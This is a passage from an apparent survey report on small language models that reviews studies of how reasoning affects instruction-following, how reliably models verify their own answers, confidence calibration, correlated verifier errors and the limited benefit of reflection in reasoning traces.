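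Li and colleagues read the replies and found that reasoning sometimes helped with structure, like valid JSON, and with unusual requirements, like using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful extra that broke one, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language. These patterns only partly match Senthil Kumar's groups. Both studies found that reasoning led to more forbidden commas. But Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped with putting quotation marks around the whole reply and hurt with staying within word limits, while Senthil Kumar found the opposite for both types of constraint.

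They also tried several remedies. In one, the model reviewed its reasoning and answer and could revise them. In another, the model decided for each prompt whether to reason, and in a third, a separately trained classifier decided. The table gives the percentage of IFEval constraints that the small instruction-tuned models met under loose scoring.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
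|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 26.6 | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.4 | 61.9 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |

The classifier recovered much of the loss, but for four of the five models no remedy did better than leaving out the reasoning. The classifier is also poorly suited to phones, because Li and colleagues built it from a 7-billion-parameter model and had to train a separate classifier for each model. Review made the two smallest models worse. A fourth remedy, putting corrected examples in the prompt, cut Llama 3.2 1B's score to 13.1 percent.

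### Constraints on mathematics problems

Skipping the reasoning is a poor option when the task needs it. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) created the MathIF benchmark to test mathematical reasoning and instruction-following together. Each of its 420 prompts combines a mathematics problem, from primary school to competition level, with one to three verifiable constraints. A reply counts as obedient only if it meets every constraint, whether or not the solution is right.

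Qwen3-14B obeyed the constraints in 50.7 percent of cases, the highest rate among the 23 reasoning models tested. Qwen3-4B reached 44.1 percent, ahead of Qwen3-8B at 37.9 percent, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 27.9 percent. The constraints also made the solutions worse. Qwen3-4B solved 68.1 percent of the problems without them and 58.6 percent with them. Qwen3-0.6B both solved the problem and obeyed every constraint in 8.8 percent of cases, almost exactly the share expected if the two were independent.

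Fu and colleagues conclude that improving a model's reasoning often makes it less obedient. They base this on comparisons of similar models after different training, and on experiments in which shorter reasoning traces improved obedience but lowered accuracy. In the ranking of models, though, those that solved more problems generally also obeyed more often. MathIF did not run its models with thinking off, so its scores cannot show how much of the disobedience comes from thinking.

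Adding constraints can lower a model's task success even when its earlier successful answer already met them. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks that a model had already solved. The researchers turned five features of the model's successful answer, such as its length, a keyword or the method, into explicit constraints, then gave the model the same task with these constraints added. The original answer would have met all five, so a perfectly consistent model would score 100 percent.

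With constraints added to the prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B still solved 64.1 percent of the tasks it had solved without them, averaged over mathematics, coding and questions that require several facts. Qwen2.5-7B still solved 65.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4 percent. Part of the loss comes from any change to the prompt, because the test includes only tasks that the model solved the first time, and some of those successes were probably lucky. When Qi and colleagues only reworded the mathematics problems to make them as long as the constrained versions, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 92.7 percent, compared with 86.5 percent when they added constraints. Rewording alone therefore produced more than half of the drop on mathematics. The remaining loss suggests that a developer should not add rules to a small model's prompt unless they are needed.

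### Instructions for the trace itself

A user may also want to control the trace, for example to read it in their own language or to keep it short and get the answer sooner. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested such control on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, each with one of six instructions for the trace: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capital letters, or avoid commas.

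The six models followed the instructions in 15.6 percent of their reasoning traces on average, compared with 57.3 percent of the time when the same instructions applied to reasoning in the visible reply. None wrote a trace in JSON or capital letters, though DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language. When Kwon and colleagues told the models that a trace did not comply and let them try again, compliance rose by an average of 16.6 points. The smallest model had 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well models small enough to run on a phone would follow such instructions.

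Kwon and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour into GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. They rewrote the model's own traces to obey the instructions, then fine-tuned it on the results. After 238 examples, the share of traces that followed the instructions rose from 11 to 27 percent, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77 to 73 percent. After another 715 examples, the share reached 44 percent and accuracy fell to 68 percent. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, since the training questions differed from the test questions. Developers can control length alone more simply, with software. Yang and colleagues describe cutting off a Qwen3 trace at a chosen length and inserting an instruction to answer at once.

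### Why thinking can make a model less obedient

Thinking may lower the pass rate because it makes answers longer on average, which leaves more room for a stray comma or capital letter. In Senthil Kumar's study, thinking lowered the pass rate on precision constraints by 8.5 points across the Qwen3 models. When the answers with and without thinking differed in length by no more than 30 percent, the loss was only 1.6 points, and stricter matching gave losses of 1.8 and 2.3 points. Length seems to account for most of the effect, but matching leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, and these may differ in other ways. Thinking also didn't make the typical answer longer, except from the smallest model. A minority of very long answers raised the average, and some of these may be the repetition that Qwen warns about.

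Evidence conflicts on whether models follow instructions less well when their reasoning traces are longer. Fu and colleagues found that they do, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful link. In Senthil Kumar's data, longer traces were associated with slightly fewer passes on planning constraints and slightly more on precision constraints. Difficult problems lead to longer traces and also make a model more likely to break a rule, so longer traces could coincide with more broken rules even if length itself did no harm.

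Another explanation concerns attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Li and colleagues measured how much attention the instructions received while the model wrote its answer:

constraint attention at step t = (1 ÷ |C|) × Σ aⱼ(t), summed over every token j in C

Here C is the set of tokens that state the constraints, |C| is their number, and aⱼ(t) is the attention on token j at step t, averaged over the model's layers and attention heads. This value usually fell when the model reasoned first. Some of the fall is automatic, because attention weights always add up to one and a reasoning trace adds hundreds of tokens that share them. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are more informative, because attention fell further on average when reasoning made the answer less obedient than when it made the answer more obedient.

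Qi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since models paid more attention to the constraints when their replies failed than when they succeeded. But Qi and colleagues counted a reply as failed when it got the task wrong, while Li and colleagues looked at broken constraints. Both results would make sense if the task and the constraints compete for the model's attention. Neither study altered the model's attention to test whether obedience or accuracy would change, so attention could be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

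The third explanation is that developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which does little to teach them to keep to a format. Kwon and colleagues suggest this as a cause of traces that break instructions but do not test it. Scores from Yang and colleagues offer some support. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, passed 59.0 percent of IFEval prompts, while Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B passed 75.0 percent.

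Yang and colleagues also measured Qwen3-32B with thinking on after successive stages of training. It scored 73.0 percent on IFEval after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone, 78.4 percent after fine-tuning on a mixture of thinking and ordinary replies, and 85.0 percent after further reinforcement learning that also rewarded instruction following. Over the same stages, its score on competition mathematics problems fell from 83.8 to 81.4 percent. The later stages therefore removed about 44 percent of the IFEval failures left after the reasoning stage, so at least that share could be avoided with thinking on. The developers trained the smaller Qwen3 models by distilling from their large ones with thinking on and off, which may be why Qwen3-8B scores as high as Qwen3-32B when both use thinking.

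## Can a small model judge its own answers?

An app can ask a model to check whether its finished answer is right. Accepting a wrong total of $1160 for the garage quote is a false acceptance, and rejecting the correct $1260 is a false rejection. Small models make both mistakes, and checking their own work can make them less accurate. Their judgement is more useful for picking the best of several attempts, though a much larger model picks considerably better from the same attempts.

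### When a check raises accuracy

Suppose an app asks the model to check every answer and to try again whenever it rejects one. Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The check wrongly rejects a share r of these, and a share s of the rejected ones are still right after the retry, so accuracy falls by ar(1 − s). Among the wrong answers, the check detects a share d and the retry repairs a share f of those, so accuracy rises by (1 − a)df. Together:

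change in accuracy = (1 − a)df − ar(1 − s)

Suppose r = 0.1, s = 0.6, d = 0.3 and f = 0.3. A model that starts at 90 percent accuracy gains 0.9 points from repairs and loses 3.6 from spoiled answers, a net loss of 2.7 points. A model that starts at 40 percent gains 5.4 points and loses 1.6, a net gain of 3.8. The two effects cancel when the starting accuracy is a = df ÷ (df + r(1 − s)), which is 69 percent here. Above that level, the check lowers accuracy because the model has too few wrong answers for repairs to make up for the right answers it spoils.

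The result also depends on how the model retries. If it starts again without seeing the rejected answer, and gets a given question right with probability p, the change is p(1 − p)(d − r). This is positive whenever the check rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. With the values above, a question with p = 0.9 gains 1.8 points instead of losing 2.7. Revising a rejected answer is riskier, because the model may change a right answer only because the check rejected it.

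*BiVerify* (2026) compares several ways of checking mathematical answers, using the same 543 right and 647 wrong answers for each. Its own method, which combines forward and backward checks, corrected 40.3 percent of the wrong answers and made 4.1 percent of the right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 45.6 to 65.7 percent. ProgCo, an earlier method that checks answers with programs, made 3.7 percent of the right answers wrong but corrected only 9.4 percent of the wrong ones, a gain of 3.4 percentage points. If these rates stayed the same for a more accurate model, ProgCo would lower accuracy when the model started above 72 percent, and BiVerify when it started above 91 percent.

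The formula assumes that only rejected answers change, but this is not always true. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model recognised only 10 percent of its errors but corrected 29 percent when asked to review its work, apparently by solving some problems again. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of its errors and corrected 27 percent. Repeating the check also changes the rates. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that over several rounds, models flagged more of their wrong answers but also rejected many more of their right ones, and overall made more right answers wrong than they corrected.

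### Self-checks on arithmetic and code

*SIEVE* (Kim, 2026) reports the most direct test on current small models. It covers six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems and HumanEval's short programming tasks. Each model worked under four conditions: no check, a plain self-check, a self-check in a separate verifier role, and a check by a stronger outside model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

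On GSM8K, the plain self-check did not raise any model's score. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points, so it lost a right answer on at least 15.5 percent of the problems. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B had smaller losses that could be due to chance. On HumanEval, the Gemma models scored somewhat higher with self-checking, but these gains were also within the margin of error. Kim concludes that reliability does not simply increase with model size.

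The outside checker made mistakes too. On its first pass, it rejected between 0 and 14.4 percent of the right answers to GSM8K problems, depending on which model had written them, and it accepted up to 89.5 percent of the wrong answers from Gemma models. The 89.5 percent figure may rest on few cases, because models that do well on GSM8K give few wrong answers. Accepting 17 of 19, for instance, would give the same percentage. It also seems unlikely that a strong model would misjudge so much school arithmetic, so some of these answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key or in how the software read them.

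Reasoning models may gain little from checking their answers partly because they already do some checking before they answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of outputs from Qwen3 models, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. The Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from a further check of their own answers, while the older models gained a little.

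### Choosing among attempts at terminal tasks

Command-line tasks give a checker more evidence, because the log of an attempt contains error messages and test results. Suvarna and colleagues gave three models 32 attempts at each of 189 such tasks. The two small models were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. The third, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters. Each attempt started in a fresh copy of the environment and was marked as a success or failure by the task's grader.

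Poor checking, which was common in the failed attempts, meant that a model tested its work but missed the properties that mattered. Attempts with no check or an irrelevant one had a separate label. The two small models and GLM-5.2 were about equally likely to carry on after they should have stopped.

More attempts helped the small models greatly. On OpenThoughts-TBLite, the easier set of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B solved 42.0 percent on a single attempt, Tmax-9B 55.1 percent and GLM-5.2 72.8 percent. With 32 attempts per task, they solved 85, 84 and 92 of the tasks at least once. Tmax's extra training therefore made it succeed more often but did not widen the range of tasks it could solve on this set. On the 89 harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, more attempts raised Qwen3.5-9B from 21.6 to 56.2 percent and Tmax-9B from 31.5 to 61.8 percent, about the same as GLM-5.2's 62.3 percent on a single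 attempt. GLM-5.2's single-attempt lead on the easier set may be larger than these scores suggest, since it averaged 79.7 percent there in a separate run of three trials with the same software.

A successful attempt is useful only if something can find it. For the next test, each model read all 32 of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts at a task and gave each one a score from 0 to 1, and the software chose the attempt with the highest score. The checker saw the commands and their output but not the private reasoning. A random choice would match pass@1 and a perfect choice would match pass@32, so the researchers measured how much of that gap each checker recovered:

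gap recovered = (success rate of the chosen attempts − pass@1) ÷ (pass@32 − pass@1)

The table gives the success rates and the share of the gap recovered, in percent, with a column for each way of choosing.

| Measure | Random choice | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: success | 42.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 64.6 | 85.0 |
| TBLite: gap recovered | 0 | 28 | 31 | 53 | 100 |
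| Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | 21.6 | 35.8 | 37.2 | 44.0 | 56.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: gap recovered | 0 | 41 | 45 | 65 | 100 |

Qwen3.5-9B gained 12.2 points on the easier set and 14.2 on the harder one by choosing among its own attempts, a much better result than the self-checks on GSM8K. The logs give it evidence to use, and the task is more forgiving because the model only has to rank attempts. If it scores all of them too generously by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But when every score is high, the ranking carries little information. On the task where Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful, it chose correctly 3 percent of the time, the same as picking at random. GLM-5.2 read the same logs and found the one successful attempt every time, so the logs contained enough evidence to identify it.

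GLM-5.2 was also better at judging the other two models' attempts, recovering 52 to 74 percent of the gap, compared with 22 to 47 percent for the small models. The method requires a lot of computation for a consumer device. On the easier set, each log can run to 48,000 tokens, so judging 32 attempts could mean reading 1.5 million tokens for one task. Most of the benefit on that set came from the first eight attempts, and judging only those would cut the reading to a quarter.

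### Confidence as a warning

A less demanding safeguard would be to have the model state how likely it is to be right, so that a person could check the doubtful cases. Suvarna and colleagues asked each model to predict its chance of success before it started each task. On TBLite, the average prediction exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three predicted success rates between 77 and 86 percent, so the weaker models were more overconfident mainly because they failed more often. On the harder tasks, these gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

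They also calculated the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and a constant estimate of 50 percent would score 0.25. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than the constant estimate. Even GLM-5.2 would have done slightly better, scoring 0.20, if it had always given its own average success rate.

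Small models also report high confidence when they answer multiple-choice questions. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, which includes popular misconceptions among its options. Every model's median confidence was between 80 and 100 on both tests. Larger models' confidence was closer to their actual accuracy because they got more answers right, not because they expressed more doubt.

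A simple statistical adjustment can correct a model's average level of confidence. Gemma 3 1B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions by 69 points on average, and an adjustment fitted on 200 questions with known answers reduced this to 3 points. But the adjustment keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Models below 2 billion parameters gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in about 50 percent of pairs, which is no better than guessing. The best model did so in 66 percent. Gemma 3 12B answered 89 percent of the science questions correctly, but its confidence was almost useless for finding the ones it got wrong.

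Shen then looked for confidence thresholds above which a model could answer alone, with 95 percent certainty that its error rate would stay below 20 percent. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, and none had one for a limit of 10 percent. The only one of the three with a model below 10 billion parameters was Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, where the model's error rate was already 12 percent without a threshold. Confidence was useful only for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where the error rate was 21.5 percent on all questions and 14.2 percent on the 44 percent of questions above the threshold.

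The problem persists in larger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

A model's internal probabilities can contain more information about whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, showed models their chosen answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of "True" as the next token. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, this probability ranked right answers above wrong ones in 88.6 percent of pairs, compared with 57.9 percent for the stated confidence in Shen's study. The comparison is not quite fair because Phalod chose each answer by the average probability of its tokens instead of letting the model pick a letter, so the model may not have made some of the errors if asked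 directly.

The method was also much less reliable on other models and questions. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 percent. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 36.3 percent, so it tended to give its wrong answers a higher probability than its correct ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a reasoning model, did no better than guessing. A developer would therefore have to test the method on the exact model and type of question before relying on it.

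### Why models accept their own errors

Part of the problem is that models are more confident in an answer when the conversation labels it as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) presented the same answers to six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. When Qwen3-4B stated its confidence as a percentage, the increase was 19.5 points.

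An app can remove this effect by presenting the answer as the user's, and calibration improved when the researchers did so. But the models rated all four options of each question, three of which were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence will tend to improve calibration on this test. The improvement doesn't necessarily mean the models became better at recognising which answers are wrong.

Models are also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors when nothing shows who made them. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers from all six. Each judgement took place in a fresh conversation that did not name the source. Even after a statistical adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all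 six models had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when it was their own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepted half of other models' wrong answers, these ratios would mean accepting 70 to 90 percent of its own.

The likely reason is that judging such an answer requires the same knowledge as producing it. When the models solved the problem again without seeing their earlier answer, they repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79 percent of cases. Hiding the earlier answer therefore does little against mistakes that come from misreading the image. Overall, the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers. That figure probably overstates the problem for everyday use, because in a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

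Asking a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would separate its answer from an alternative, then examine the image for that detail without seeing either answer. In their test, this caught 2,809 (23.9 percent) of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but overturned 1,064 (12.1 percent) of the correct ones. As in the formula above, whether the check helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

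### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

A model can easily check some answers that it found hard to produce. For instance, checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less on questions about specialised facts, where a model needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it.

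*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with five larger models. One task was to find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, and a model can check its answer by substituting the values into the formula. When the models reviewed their answers, Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6 to 65.0 percent, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1 percent of the problems. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the review slightly lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score, because the model corrected wrong answers on 12.75 percent of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25 percent.

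Facts are sometimes easier to check than this suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could give the answer themselves. The gap between checking and answering shrank as training continued. After training on an updated answer, the models gave it when asked but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A small model could therefore approve an outdated fact that it would no longer state.

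### A second model as the checker

If a model tends to repeat its own errors, a different model may catch them. Lu and colleagues measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own. After reasoning training, Qwen models became better at judging other families' answers but more likely to accept their own mistakes.

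A second model does not have to write anything to be useful. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first one's answer and measured how improbable it found each token:

disagreement = exp(−(1 ÷ T) × Σ log pᵥ(t)), summed over the T tokens of the answer

Here pᵥ(t) is the probability that the second model gives to token t given the text before it. High disagreement between the models suggests an error. The models had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, disagreement ranked wrong answers above right ones in 73 percent of pairs on average, compared with 59 percent for the first model's own uncertainty. When Qwen2.5-7B read answers from OLMo-7B, disagreement did so in 90 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for OLMo's own uncertainty.

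The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, where most pairs of models reached only about 65 to 70 percent. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better guide. A phone would need memory for both models. If one model is clearly stronger, it may be simpler to use that one to answer. On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72 percent of the questions correctly and OLMo-7B only 56 percent.

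An app with a network connection could instead send answers to a larger model, but a cheap checker may miss more errors as the small model improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check GSM8K answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12 percent of the wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55 percent of those from the 14-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. The rate levelled off between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

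Stronger checkers caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. On difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5 percent. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46 percent of all answers when only 39 percent were wrong, which implies it rejected about 15 percent of the right ones. If each rejection sends the question to the expensive model, much of the saving from using a small model is lost.

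### Checkers that share blind spots

Adding more checks seems like an obvious way to catch the remaining errors, but it works well only if the checks fail on different answers. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when they do not. Suppose a share p of answers are right, every check accepts all the right answers, and a particular wrong answer passes each check with probability α. Some errors are more convincing than others, so α varies. Among the answers that pass k checks:

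share right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × E[αᵏ])

E[αᵏ] is the average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers. If α were the same for every error, each check would remove the same fraction of the remaining errors. When α varies, the first checks remove the obvious errors, leaving those most likely to pass again. The table shows Han's example, in which half the answers are right and a check accepts 30 percent of the wrong ones on average. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer.

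| Checks passed | Percent right if checks are independent | Percent right if checks share blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 97.4 | 91.3 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 95.3 |
| 10 | more than 99.99 | 98.2 |

After five checks, the true error rate is about 20 times what a developer would expect if the checks were independent. If half the answers are right and a fifth of the errors pass every check, no number of checks can raise the share of accepted answers that are right above 83 percent. Extra checks can do harm when they tend to reject certain right answers, such as correct but unusual code, because repeated checking may remove those faster than it removes convincing errors. These are mathematical results with made-up values, so they show how correlation between checks matters but not how large it is in practice.

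Studies of voting among models provide measurements. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine mostly large models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. The best single judge matched or beat the whole panel.

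Small models seem to share fewer errors than larger models do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested five open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, each with two different prompts, on choosing the better of two responses. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 on a shared set of 400 response pairs. This agrees with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

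However, making errors more independently does not make up for weak judgement. On those 400 pairs, the five small models were right 66 percent of the time on average with a single prompt, and running all five and taking a majority vote raised this to only 70.5 percent. The three frontier models were individually right about 92 percent of the time. Han recommends changing the kind of check instead of adding more of the same, for example by using a tool or another source of evidence. For the garage quote, a calculator would catch the wrong total of $1160 if the model copied the two prices correctly.

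## Does reflection repair a small model's mistakes?

Small reasoning models often recheck their work in the thinking trace, but this reflection repairs few mistakes. It helps mainly when the model already has a fair chance of reaching the right answer, and much less when it lacks a necessary fact or a workable approach.

### What a "wait" changes

Counting reflective words is a poor way to tell whether they help. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that two distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, were less accurate on competition mathematics when their traces contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm". Hard problems could explain this, since they lead to both more of these words and more wrong answers.

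Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, avoided the problem by comparing continuations from the same point in the same trace. They stopped a trace partway, had the model continue from there several times, and counted how often it ended with the right answer. They call this share the value of the reasoning state:

V(s) = (continuations from s that end correctly) ÷ N

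Here s is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and N, the number of continuations, was eight. If six of the eight reach the correct total of $1260, the value is 0.75.

The researchers then looked for points where a model had written one of nine words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might or check. From each point, eight continuations kept the word. Another eight started just before it, and the software banned all nine words:

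effect of reflecting = V(word kept) − V(all nine words banned)

They did this at about 13,400 points in traces from five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Gemma 4 models (E2B, E4B and a 12-billion-parameter version). The problems came from mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even the smaller models used the nine words often, but doing so raised their chance of success less than it did for larger models. Small models' main weakness is therefore not a failure to express doubt.

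The ban lasted for the whole continuation, so the test measures the effect of reflection from that point onwards, not the effect of one word. The ban also blocked ordinary uses of "might" and "check", and a model could still express doubt in other words. Each model worked only on problems it solved in 25 to 75 percent of its attempts, so the larger models probably faced harder problems, which complicates the comparison between sizes.

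Complete changes of strategy are much rarer than words of doubt. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected more than a million traces during the reinforcement learning of three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A language model judge found a change of strategy in only about 6.3 percent of them. These traces were usually less accurate than the others, and changes did not become more common as training continued.

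### Execution and knowledge bottlenecks

Lee and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model gets stuck. In an execution bottleneck, the model can reach the right answer from its current state but does not do so reliably. In a knowledge bottleneck, it needs information that it cannot reliably recover by thinking further. In practice, they counted a state as an execution bottleneck if at least one of eight continuations succeeded, and as a knowledge bottleneck if none did.

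One of Lee and colleagues' medical examples shows the second kind. A patient with an artificial heart valve had anaemia, and the small model failed to choose the right next test in all eight continuations. A stronger model, which they had trained the small one to consult, then supplied the fact that leaks around such valves commonly cause this anaemia. With that fact added, the small model chose the right test in seven of eight continuations, although the fact did not mention the test.

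Reflection helped mostly in execution bottlenecks, especially when the continuations had given many different answers. After reflection, more of the answers were correct and they varied less, which means the model settled more often on a solution it could already find.

A second experiment tested what helps in knowledge bottlenecks. The researchers stopped wrong traces at 20, 50, 80 or 90 percent of their length and added either a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, is that correct?", a relevant hint from a much larger model, or a hint written for a different problem. The unrelated hint did little, the prompt to reconsider helped modestly, and the relevant hint helped far more. The unrelated hint is a useful control because resampling from a state with no successes can't lower the success rate, so even a useless addition may seem to help slightly.

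Knowledge bottlenecks were much more common in science than in mathematics. This makes sense because a science question often depends on a specific fact, while a model can derive much of what it needs for a mathematics problem. But "knowledge" means different things in the two subjects. Science hints mainly supplied missing facts, while mathematics hints described the key strategy. A model that benefits from a mathematics hint may already know all the relevant theorems but not have thought of the right approach.

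Some of these states may also come from a bad start. If the second experiment used the same selection of problems as the first, the model had already solved each one in at least a quarter of its attempts, so it could not have lacked the necessary knowledge entirely. The trace may have led it towards a wrong approach that it then failed to abandon. In that case, starting again could help as much as a hint.

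Larger models generally benefited more from a relevant hint. The benefit fell for the largest model in each family, but only because its remaining problems were different. On problems that it shared with the next smaller model, the largest model still gained more. So although small models get stuck for lack of information more often, they make less use of it when they receive it.

Eight continuations are too few to establish that a model cannot solve a problem. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is:

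P(no success in N continuations) = (1 − p)ᴺ

If each continuation from a state has a 10 percent chance of success, eight continuations will all fail 43 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues checked how much this matters by running 64 new continuations from each of 160 states in Qwen3-4B's failed traces. Of the 76 states with no success in the first eight, 28 had at least one by the 64th. Even 64 may be too few, since with a 2 percent chance of success, all 64 would fail 27 percent of the time.

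A knowledge bottleneck is therefore best understood as a state in which success is unlikely but possible. In the 28 reclassified states, relevant hints still helped substantially, while prompts to reconsider did little.

### How much reflection adds after the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer in the trace and then keep going. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what the extra text adds. It used a language model to find every possible answer stated in a trace, then compared the first with the final answer. The comparison covered eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the averages for the five small models and the largest one.

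| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 5,061 | 894 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 7,900 | 2,633 |
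| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (685B) | 89.1 | 90.6 | 7,189 | 3,114 |

Across all eight models, reflection after the first answer added only 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90 percent of the reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one.

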